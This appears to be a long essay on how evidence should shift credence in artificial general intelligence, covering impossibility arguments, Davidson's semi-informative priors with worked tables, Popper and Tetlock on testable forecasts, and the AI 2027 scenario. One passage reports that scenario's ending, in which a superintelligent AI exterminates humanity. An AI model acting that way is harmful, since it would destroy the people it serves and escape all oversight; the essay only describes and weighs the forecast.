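A claimed proof should change a person's credence according to how likely she thinks it is to be sound. Suppose her credence in human-level AI by 2060 would be 0.5 without the proof, and almost 0 if she were sure the proof was sound. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that it is sound, her credence should be about 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. If she reads Guerzhoy's reply and decides the chance is only 5%, her credence should rise to about 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. It should not rise above 0.5, because a failed proof that something is impossible is not evidence that it will happen.

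The prediction that current systems are decoys is hard to test. A theorem about what happens as n grows does not specify how large n must be before learning becomes hopeless, so success on any particular set of tasks cannot contradict it. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. If they applied this to every test a system passed, no result could count against them. But they also predict that rigorous, unbiased tests will quickly reveal large differences between AI and people. That prediction can be refuted if they specify in advance which tests are rigorous enough.

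### The argument from the brain

The main positive argument for AGI starts from the human brain, a physical system that has general intelligence. If the brain's abilities depend on how its matter is arranged, and not on having grown inside an animal, an artificial system with a suitable arrangement could have them too.

Children are evidence against a broad reading of the theorem. Within a few years, they learn to behave like people from a limited number of imperfect examples. If human thought is computation, as the theorem assumes, then at least one kind of system can learn human behaviour. A defender of the theorem can reply that children start with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and that finding the right starting point may be the intractable part. That is reasonable, but it changes the question from whether any system can learn human behaviour to how hard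 it is to find one that can.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the argument from the brain more directly. They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because people, and the processes that make them intelligent, are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They stress that people act in environments that are not ergodic, which roughly means that even a very long record of the past is not a reliable guide to what may happen next. They also dispute the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system.

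If Landgrebe and Smith are right about that principle, brains show that matter can be intelligent, but not that software can be. However, an AGI doesn't have to reproduce the behaviour of any particular person. Computers can simulate realistic weather even though they can't forecast the weather on a given day next year. Similarly, a system might match people's abilities without predicting what any of them will do. People also cope with unprecedented situations, so such situations cannot by themselves make general intelligence impossible. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that brains cope by some means that no machine could share.

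### What evolution's success shows

Some philosophers and technologists go further and use the brain to predict that engineers will succeed. David Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, so people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, since birds and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it.

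Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that human-level AI is easy to build. They define human-level AI as systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. They compare two hypotheses, Non-hard Intelligence and Hard Intelligence. Under the first, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Under the second, it takes extraordinary luck and evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

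Whether intelligence evolves often or almost never, everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve will live on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect. It is the reverse of a telescope that would show nothing even if a teapot were there, because this search always succeeds. If both hypotheses make this observation certain, the likelihood ratio is 1, and our existence is not evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve.

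Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right calculation. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. You wake and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group. You were certain to be in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people. This makes tails 100 times as probable as heads before you learn your room number. The two effects cancel, so the probability of heads is one half.

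The second assumption, applied to evolution, multiplies the odds in favour of Non-hard Intelligence by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm any realistic evidence against it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. The same assumption would also require anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like themselves to become certain of it. Someone who finds this unacceptable needs evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee we would see.

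Animals outside the human line provide some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use on their own. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of us. Observers were bound to find intelligence in their own lineage, but not in octopuses, so octopuses are evidence that memory and tool use are not extremely hard to evolve. They are weaker evidence about human-level intelligence, because octopus brains may work in ways that do not scale up. All these animals also inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have been a very lucky accident.

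The timing of evolution also gives some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. If intelligence required many improbable steps, a planet that completed them all would usually do so near the end of its habitable period. The Earth may stay habitable for about another billion years. In one model with seven such steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as the Earth did. The model also suggests that at most one of these steps occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. However, intelligence took over four billion years to appear, which is evidence against its being very easy to evolve.

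Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument, but not severely. The argument must still assume that engineers can match what evolution did, and a task that was feasible for evolution might be very hard for them. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 managed 10¹⁶, and another century of progress at that period's pace would have fallen just short of the low end of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as its work on immune systems, but nobody knows whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

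The selection effect has no bearing on the in-principle claim. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it is physically possible.

### Doubting one method and doubting all of them

Many prominent sceptics doubt that a particular method will lead to AGI, which is a much weaker claim than that no method will. In September 2026, the magazine Alliancy reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting text, whereas LeCun has proposed a system that learns to predict how the world will respond to its actions. His proposal suggests that he doesn't think every method will fail.

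The linguist Emily Bender is more hostile to the industry's claims, but her best-known argument is also about one method. She and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They accepted that AI was improving rapidly on the field's own tests, but asked whether researchers were working toward the right goal. Their argument does not rule out systems that also learn how words relate to things in the world.

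*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) likewise criticises statistical learning and argues that general intelligence requires exact learning, which aims for a rule that is right every time instead of on most examples. Researchers have trained language-model architectures on long addition and multiplication, but the models still make mistakes on numbers longer than those they trained on.

When a person gives up on one method of building AGI, her credence that AGI will arrive by a given date should fall more than her credence that it will arrive eventually. In this invented example, she divides her credence among the methods that might produce the first AGI, then becomes certain that language models never will.

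| Claim | Through language models | Through other methods | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| AGI at some time | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

She rules out possibilities that had a total credence of 0.45, then divides the remaining credence in each row by 0.55. Her credence in AGI by 2035 falls by almost two thirds, because it depended largely on language models, but her credence that someone will eventually build AGI falls by only about a seventh. LeCun can therefore be very sceptical about the near future and still expect human-level AI some day, whereas Landgrebe and Smith cannot expect it at any date because their argument covers every method.

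### Whether the in-principle claim lacks evidence

There is evidence for the in-principle claim. Human brains are strong evidence that a physical system can have general intelligence. They are weaker evidence that a digital computer can, because a computer might not be able to reproduce what matters about the brain.

The human brain is evidence that AGI is possible, but it is easy to overlook because nobody remembers learning that people can think. The brain is already part of everyone's prior, so someone can reasonably be confident that AGI is possible without having seen any progress towards it.

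People who say there is no evidence for AGI may mean that nobody has built it, or that nobody knows a method that will work. Either would be a reason to doubt that AGI will eventually be built. It would also be a reason to doubt predictions that AGI will arrive by a particular date, which the existence of the human brain does much less to support. The strength of that reason depends on how likely earlier attempts were to succeed.

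## Seven decades of AI research without AGI and what they show

AI became a field of research at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organisers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. By 2026 researchers had been trying to build human-level AI for 70 years, and many sceptics think their lack of success shows that AGI is far off or will never come. Some people say the latest attempts have succeeded, but the calculations here assume they have not. Forecasters have tried to calculate how much the lack of success should count as evidence, starting from a rule for predicting whether the sun will rise.

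### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of successes by the number of trials would make her certain of the next sunrise after seeing only one. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that the same method also fails for AGI, because 65 years without success would put the chance of success next year at zero.

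Laplace's solution, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally probable. If each year of AI research is a trial, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(n + 2). It starts at 1/2, falls to 1/12 after ten years, and is 1/72, or about 1.4%, after 70.

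The rule's early forecasts sound unreasonable, even though a chance of 1.4% a year may sound reasonable. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson multiplies the chances of failure in each of the first ten years: 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11. Anyone at Dartmouth who followed Laplace's rule would have been 91% confident of AGI within ten years. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. Davidson argues that because the rule starts out much too optimistic, it is still too optimistic after accounting for the failures.

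The forecasts also depend on how long a trial is assumed to last. Laplace's rule gives an 83% chance of success in the first ten years if a trial lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts a month, because it gives the first trial an even chance of success whatever its length. An agnostic who gives every open claim a credence of 0.5 has the same problem, because her opinion changes when she lists the possibilities differently.

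A shorter summary of Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives an example of what the rule ignores. Someone who sees a month-old building might guess that it will stand for about another month. But most buildings stand for many years, and she should consider that as well as this building's age.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the user choose four inputs. He defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would be paid. Karnofsky took his starting probabilities of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100 from this work.

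The most important input is the first-trial probability, f, which is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It represents how hard AGI seemed before anyone had tried to build it. Laplace's rule sets f at 1/2.

Another input, the number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures change the estimate. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

1 ÷ (1/f + n/v)

Suppose f is 1/100 and 100 trials fail. With one virtual success, the chance of success on the next trial drops from 1/100 to 1/200. With ten, it drops to 1/110, as if the forecaster had been almost sure from the start how hard AGI was. With 0.1, it drops to 1/1,100, which would make sense only if she had thought AGI was either very easy or very hard. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With one virtual success, as in Laplace's rule, the formula becomes 1/(1/f + n), where n is the number of failed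 trials.

The user must also choose a start date, before which failures do not count. Davidson mainly uses 1956, but one could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC. Starting then would add almost 7,000 failures and, with f at 1/300, reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2%. But technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times, so those years should count for less. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years before 1956 count as 139 to 220 trials, and the chance is about 3%.

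The last input is what counts as a trial. The simplest choice is a calendar year, but he also tries defining trials by growth in research effort and in computing power.

### How hard did AGI look in 1956?

Nobody can measure f directly, so Davidson compares AGI with other things people have tried to do. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 such achievements, which took a median of 75 years. With one virtual success, the chance of success reaches 50% after 1/f − 1 trials, so a median of 75 years would suggest an f of about 1/76.

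But a list of achievements leaves out the projects that failed, just as popular stories about Rutherford leave out the technologies that experts were right to dismiss. Davidson tries to correct for this by assuming only a 25% chance of success in the first century, which gives an f of about 1/300.

Davidson also considers how rarely technology transforms work and society. He suggests two good examples in the last 10,000 years, the Neolithic Revolution and the Industrial Revolution. After allowing for today's faster progress, he concludes that f should be below 1/130. Mathematicians solve about one in 170 notable conjectures each year, which suggests a similar figure, although he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. He also sets a rough ceiling of 1/100, because applying a higher value to every ambitious technology now under development could imply that an implausible number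 would soon succeed.

Davidson settles on a range for f from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and calls all of these arguments fairly weak. His reviewers proposed other comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. A forecaster who thought AGI was similar to those ambitions would choose a much lower f.

Epoch AI mistakenly reports 4% as Tom Davidson's best guess for f, the chance that the first year of AI research would produce AGI. The 4% is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 when he treats each calendar year as a trial. If f had been 4%, the chance of AGI by 2020 would have been 73%.

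### What 70 failures change

To find the chance of success within the next k trials, a forecaster multiplies together the chances that each one fails and subtracts the result from 1. With one virtual success, most of the terms cancel, leaving:

chance of success within k trials = k ÷ (1/f − 1 + n + k)

The table applies this formula to the ten years after the Dartmouth workshop and the ten years after 2026. The figures are new calculations from Davidson's model, since his own stop at 2020.

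| First-trial probability | Chance within ten years, from 1956 | Chance within ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 90.9% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

A forecaster who started with Laplace's rule has had to lower her estimate sharply. But one who started with an f of 1/300 never expected quick success, so 70 years of failure have lowered her estimate only from 3.2% to 2.6%. Her estimate is now much lower than the other forecaster's mainly because she thought from the start that AGI would probably take centuries.

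Davidson reaches the same conclusion about the years up to 2020. In his model, the lack of AGI by then is a good reason not to put the chance of AGI by 2036 above about 15%, but it cannot justify a figure below 5%. Someone who gives a lower figure needs another reason, such as a low prior or evidence about the systems themselves. Disbelief in Russell's teapot likewise rests on a low prior, whereas disbelief in Santa Claus rests on the absence of evidence we would expect to find. A sceptic who says AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon "because they have been trying for 70 years" is probably relying on a low prior without saying so.

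The failures are much stronger evidence against early optimism. Suppose someone in 1956 had thought Laplace's rule and an f of 1/300 equally likely to be the right starting point. The probability of 70 failures in a row is 1/71, or 1.4%, under Laplace's rule, and 299/369, or 81%, with an f of 1/300. She should now give Laplace's rule a credence of 1.7%. Davidson recommends updating this way to anyone who is unsure which inputs to use, because a forecaster who keeps fixed weights on competing models will contradict herself.

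### Adding the chance that AGI is impossible

However low f is, the model implies that researchers will eventually succeed if they keep trying. If f is 1/300, the chance that they have still not succeeded after m years is 299 ÷ (299 + m). This chance falls to 50% after 299 years, 10% after 2,691 years and 1% after 29,601 years, and it approaches zero as m grows.

This happens because the model spreads credence over values of p above 0 and gives none to p being exactly 0. Anyone who uses it has therefore assumed that someone will eventually build AGI. The model can help them think about dates, but its prediction that AGI will eventually arrive is not evidence that it will.

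Davidson recognises this and adds a separate possibility that AGI is impossible, which in the model means that research will never produce it, however long it continues. This would make the eventual claim false but not necessarily the in-principle claim, since AGI might be physically possible but too hard for anyone to build. Someone convinced by the argument from the brain could therefore still give this kind of impossibility a credence of 20%.

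If AGI is impossible, 70 failures are certain. If it is possible and f is 1/300, their probability is 299/369. Starting from a credence of 20% that AGI is impossible, Bayes' rule gives:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 299/369) = 0.236

Her credence that AGI is impossible should rise from 20% to about 24%. If she had started with Laplace's rule, it should have risen to about 95%. The next table shows why the results differ. It again applies the model to 70 failures and does not reproduce Davidson's results.

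| First-trial probability | Chance of success by 2026, if AGI is possible | Credence in 2026 that AGI is impossible | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 98.6% | 94.7% | 0.7% |
| 1/10 | 88.6% | 68.7% | 3.5% |
| 1/100 | 41.4% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
| 1/300 | 19.0% | 23.6% | 2.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 6.5% | 21.1% | 0.7% |

A failure is evidence of impossibility only to the extent that the forecaster expected success. Under Laplace's rule, AGI had a 98.6% chance of arriving by 2026 if it was possible at all, so its absence is as informative as a failed search for alien signals that had the same chance of detecting any that existed. With an f of 1/300, AGI's chance of arriving was only 19%, so the 70 years without it are much weaker evidence. The forecaster who used Laplace's rule would have raised her credence in impossibility from 20% to 50% after only three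 years of failure. With an f of 1/300, this would take 897 years.

If we assume AGI is possible, Laplace's rule gives the highest chance of AGI in the next ten years. If we allow that AGI may be impossible, as in the last column, the rule gives a chance about as low as starting with an f of 1/1,000, because a forecaster who began so optimistic has to treat the failures as strong evidence that AGI is impossible. Davidson treats these large shifts towards impossibility as a strong reason to choose an f below 1/20, and a weak reason to choose one below 1/100.

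This reasoning should not persuade someone who had strong grounds for optimism in 1956. She cannot lower her original expectations afterwards just to avoid the conclusion. But most people thinking about AGI today made no forecast in 1956 and have to work out what was reasonable to expect then. They already know that AGI did not arrive quickly, so they might choose a low f partly for that reason and then count the same failures again.

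### Counting research and computing power

A forecaster might count research effort instead of years, since a year in which ten people work on AI is very different from one in which many thousands do. Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. If this total grows by the same percentage every year, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

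He assumes that a typical field grows at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. His preferred estimate for AI is about 11%, based on the number of published papers. At that rate, a year of AI research counts as about 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 failures, and the next 16 years as about 40 new chances. With an f of 1/300 for each typical year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is:

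40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

This is nearly twice the 4.2% he gets by counting calendar years. Faster growth means more failures in the past, which lowers the estimate, but also more chances in the future, which raises it by more. The same method applied to 70 years of failure gives a 5% chance of AGI in the next ten years, instead of 2.6%. It also makes the failures slightly stronger evidence that AGI is impossible, raising a 20% prior for impossibility to 28% instead of 24%.

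Davidson also considered counting each year of one researcher's work as a separate trial instead of using percentages, so that a field with twice as many people would have twice as many chances. If the number of researchers kept growing exponentially, this method would concentrate the probability of AGI in a few decades, and a thousand years of failure would not change how confident forecasters were of success in the next year. He rejected the method because nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI will need.

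For computing power, he defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop an AI system. The price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, so this definition gives a very large number of trials. He decides how much each trial should count by comparing computing with research. Over seven years, better algorithms reduced the computing needed to reach a given score on the ImageNet photographs by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. Over the same period, total AI research roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing.

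He also has to guess how much developers will spend. In 2020 the largest training run, for the language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. He considers two figures for the cost of the largest run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. If f is 1/300, the chance of AGI by then is 7% with the lower figure and 13% with the higher. Developers had already passed $100 million by 2026.

Some of his other calculations use estimates from biology, and they show how much the start date can matter. One version assumes an even chance of AGI by the time developers use as much computing as a human brain does in its first 30 years, which he puts at about 10²⁴ operations. GPT-3 had used almost a third of that, so under this assumption the lack of AGI by 2020 is surprising, and it raises a 20% prior for impossibility to 38%.

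Another version assumes an even chance of AGI by the time developers use as much computing as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. It counts failures only from 10²¹ operations, enough to run a human brain for about two weeks. Developers had passed that point very recently, so almost no failures count, and the credence that AGI is impossible rises only to 22%. This version puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 17%, compared with 12% for the version based on a single lifetime, even though it assumes that AGI will probably need far more computing.

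These differences make it hard to settle the question from the record of failure. The historical facts are the same in every version, but the number of failures ranges from almost none to several thousand, depending on how the forecaster counts them. To choose a way of counting, she first has to decide what drives progress in AI.

### Was there a first trial?

Critics of the model object that AI research never had a "first trial" in any useful sense, and that the chance of success cannot have been the same in 1957 as in 2020. The ancient Greeks, for example, could not have made an electric light bulb however many of them had tried. Inventors made glowing filaments early in the nineteenth century, but took decades to develop a bulb that was cheap and lasted long enough to sell widely. Defenders of the model could point to Thomas Edison's laboratory, which tested thousands of plant fibres as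 filaments, each with some small chance of working, but it did so only after other inventors had worked out most of what was needed.

The critics are right that the model misrepresents how the chance of success changes over time. It implies that 1957 was the most likely year for AGI as seen from 1956, because the chance of success falls with each failure and later trials happen only if earlier ones fail. Real research usually has almost no chance of success at first and a better chance later.

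Davidson accepts that assuming a constant chance is unrealistic, and tests how much the assumption matters. In one alternative, researchers must complete several independent tasks, each of unknown difficulty, to reach AGI. This makes success very unlikely in the early years. He keeps the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%, the figure that an f of 1/300 implies, so the probability removed from the early years moves to later ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks, and to 6.9% with 100. In another, researchers must complete the steps in order, and after about 50 years the chance of success in any given year is within a factor of two of the original model's.

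These results are reassuring only to a forecaster who doesn't know how many tasks remain. Suppose she knows that three independent tasks are still unsolved after 64 years, and she applies Laplace's rule to each. Each task has a 20% chance of being solved within 16 years, so the chance of solving all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%, even if researchers have already solved hundreds of others. In practice the tasks would probably not be independent, since a method that solved one might help with the rest, and the chance of solving all three would then be higher. Still, a forecaster who has good information about the remaining tasks should use it.

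The objection to assuming a constant chance of success also weakens the sceptic's argument from 70 years of failure. If nobody could have built AGI with the computers of the 1960s, that decade's failures were certain whether or not AGI is possible. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it is for an astronomer's failure to find Russell's teapot, which is too small for telescopes to see.

One of Davidson's alternative start dates is 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have. Counting from then leaves only 26 years of failure by 2026. With f at 1/300, those years would raise a 20% credence in impossibility to just over 21%, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years would be 3.0%. Davidson's critics and people who think AGI is close can therefore agree that the early decades show very little. A sceptic who cites those decades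 as evidence has to argue that researchers had a real chance of success at the time.

### Davidson's results and the evidence he left out

Davidson published these estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. They are now mainly of historical interest.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
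| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The combined figures include a 10 to 20% prior probability that AGI is impossible. His combined estimates for AGI by 2100 were 5%, 20% and 35%. When he also assumed that nobody would build AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%, mostly because fewer years remained. In the version that counts calendar years, five more years without AGI and five fewer years in which to build it lower the estimate from 4.2% to 2.9%. The estimate would have fallen almost as far if the five extra years without AGI had not counted as evidence.

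Davidson deliberately leaves out most of what people know about AI. He asks what someone should believe if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly update on how many people were working on AI, how much computing they were using and whether they had built AGI. She would know that scientists had often achieved ambitious goals in other fields, but not what any AI system could do, how its abilities compared with a person's, or what AI researchers expected. She would also have to ignore theorems from computer science, including any sound proof that AGI is intractable.

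For this reason he calls the result a prior and expects people to update it. In 2020 he thought that evidence about AI systems should lower the estimates for the next few years, because the best systems were still far from AGI. He said they could not match people at tasks such as running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research. But surveys of AI researchers gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than his model did.

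By 2026 there was much more evidence of this kind. AI systems could hold long conversations, write working software and do parts of a research project, although those tested in 2025 had poor long-term memory. The woman in isolation would know none of this, so her update for 2025 would differ from her update for 1965 only because there were more researchers and computers.

Very little evidence about capabilities can outweigh the whole record of failure. With an f of 1/300, 70 failures lower the chance of AGI within ten years from 3.2% to 2.6%. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.23 in favour of AGI within ten years would bring it back to 3.2%. Stronger evidence would soon make the original prior almost irrelevant. Suppose a forecaster thinks that systems as capable as those of 2026 had a 60% chance of existing by now if AGI is less than ten years away, and a 6% chance if it is not.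 Her likelihood ratio is 10, so her credence in AGI within ten years should rise from 2.6% to 21%.

Other people will disagree with her about that ratio. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end might expect them to become just as impressive whether or not AGI was near, which would make the ratio close to 1 and leave her credence at about 2.6%. A ratio of 2 would raise it to about 5%, and a ratio of 100 to about 73%. Counting 26 failures instead of 70 makes far less difference, so it is much more useful for forecasters to argue about what current systems show than about how long researchers have been trying.

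Davidson also warns that the model is of little use when people have reliable evidence that it leaves out. Nobody would use it to predict the release of the next iPhone if Apple had already announced the date. Evidence about AI capabilities is much harder to interpret than an announcement from Apple. A forecaster who doubts that she can interpret it should use a likelihood ratio closer to 1, which keeps her credence closer to the prior.

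## Dated forecasts of AGI and how an open-ended claim can be refuted

Davidson's model gives a probability for every future year, so people can check it as the years pass. A claim that AGI will arrive some day, with no date, is much harder to check, for reasons the philosopher Karl Popper explained in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934).

### Popper on claims that something exists

Suppose someone claims that a white raven exists at some place and time. Finding one would prove her right, but no number of black ravens could prove her wrong, because nobody can search every place and time. By contrast, a single white raven would refute the claim that all ravens are black, which no number of black ravens could prove.

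The claim that someone will eventually build AGI is like the claim about the white raven. One AGI would verify it, but a thousand years without one would not refute it, because someone might still succeed the year after. The claim that AGI is impossible is like the claim that all ravens are black, so a single success would refute it, provided people agreed that the system was an AGI.

Popper thought scientists should prefer claims that could be shown to be false. By that standard, "AGI is impossible" is a better scientific claim than "AGI is possible", because building an AGI would refute it. That doesn't make it more probable, since a claim can be testable and still be false.

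Popper's point is about observations. A mathematical proof that covered every possible method could still refute the claim that AGI will eventually arrive. Even if it were sound, the proof by van Rooij and colleagues would not cover every method.

### A date, a definition and a judge

The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that many expert forecasts are too vague to check. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the example of a warning that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis", which gives no deadline and doesn't define a crisis. To fix this, Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited.

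Forecasts of AGI also need a judge, because people disagree about what counts. A refutable forecast could be worded, "By 31 December 2035, at least seven members of a named panel of ten will agree that one AI system can do every desk job as well as a good professional." If fewer than seven agree by that day, the forecast is false. Without the date, the forecaster could keep asking for more time; without the definition, she could choose an easier one afterwards; and without the panel, she could judge the forecast correct herself.

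The wording of the definition can change the forecast date of AGI by years. An AI system might be able to do 90% of office jobs long before employers have used it to replace even half of those jobs. People who bet on AGI therefore need to agree whether they are betting on what a system can do or on how many jobs it has replaced.

A dated forecast can also fail for reasons that have little to do with whether AGI is achievable. A war that stopped computer chip production could make the 2035 forecast false and leave the claim that AGI will eventually be built almost as probable as before.

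Waiting for the deadline is little use if the forecast is that AI will kill everyone, as Harford points out. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which forecasters also estimate the probability of smaller disasters, starting from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, because people can observe these and might learn from them about the larger risks. Forecasters of AGI can likewise predict what AI systems will achieve along the way.

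### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. The forecast is unusually clear because it sets a date and a standard, "any work", so demanding that machines had obviously not met it by 1985.

Simon could still have replied that he was wrong only about the date. How much that reply should have cost him depends on how confident he had been. Let *e* be a person's credence that someone will build AGI at some time, and *d* her credence that it will happen by a given deadline. If the deadline passes without AGI, she has to rule out possibilities that had a total credence of *d*. Her new credence in the eventual claim is:

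(e − d) ÷ (1 − d)

The table applies this to three people who all start with a credence of 0.85 in the eventual claim.

| Credence that AGI will arrive by the deadline | Credence in the eventual claim after the deadline passes |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 |

A person who thought AGI was unlikely to arrive by the deadline should lose almost no confidence that it will eventually arrive when the deadline passes without it. Someone who gave AGI a 0.80 probability of arriving by the deadline and only 0.05 of arriving later should now think that it will probably never arrive. Her credence would fall to zero only if she had given later dates no probability at all.

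People whose forecast date passes without AGI rarely lower their credence this far. That may be reasonable if they have since learned something that makes later dates more probable than they thought, but they should be able to say what it is.

Another of Simon's forecasts shows why a missed date is not a refutation. In 1957 he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. In 1967 a sceptic would have been right to lower her credence that computers would ever play so well, and wrong to treat the matter as closed. (This is one case picked with hindsight, so it says nothing about how often late forecasts come true.)

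### AI 2027

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people during 2027. The scenario has two endings, and in one of them a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity in 2030.

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and critic of scenarios like *AI 2027*, pointed out in November 2026 that the year in its title was about six weeks away (*Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker 2026). He also reported, fairly, that 2027 was the authors' "modal (most likely) year" when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The passage he quotes about the extermination is set in mid-2030, though a reader might take him to mean that the scenario has everyone dying in 2027.

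The difference between a mode and a median matters for deciding when such a forecast has failed. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances of first arriving in each year:

| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 38% |

She thinks AGI is most likely to first arrive in 2027, but she gives that year a 15% chance. Her median is 2030, because her probabilities through that year add up to 51%. If 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI, she removes the 20% she had given those years and divides each remaining probability by 0.8. Her median then moves to 2032, even though the later years are as likely relative to one another as before. If she began 95% confident that AGI will eventually arrive, her confidence falls only to 94%.

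So the end of 2027 will be a weak test of this forecaster, and of the scenario's authors if their opinions were similar. It would be a much harder test for someone who repeated the title as a confident prediction.

The scenario also contains many smaller predictions, which its authors could check sooner. In early 2026 they graded the predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had progressed at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, the 32 months from April 2025 to December 2027 would become about 49 months, ending around May 2029. This is only a rough guide, because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI systems do more of the research, and a slower start would also delay that speedup.

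This grading is good practice, although authors who grade their own work have an interest in the result. It also gives critics specific points to argue about, such as the 65% figure, or why a scenario that was wrong about the pace in its first year should be right about the outcome.

### A prediction that there will be no AGI by 2030

Sceptics can make dated forecasts too. In 2025 one predicted on an internet forum that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI and that AGI would "still not be imminent". Given a definition of AGI, its arrival before that date would refute the first half of the forecast. Whether AGI is "imminent" is much harder to judge. The sceptic could make that half testable by naming a group of forecasters and predicting that on that day they will give AGI less than, say, a 10% chance of arriving within five years.

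The author gave many reasons to doubt that AGI was near. Surveys of experts suggested that it was decades away, AI had done little for productivity, and investors did not seem to expect AGI soon. One of the more specific reasons was that the best AI systems at the time solved fewer than 5% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy.

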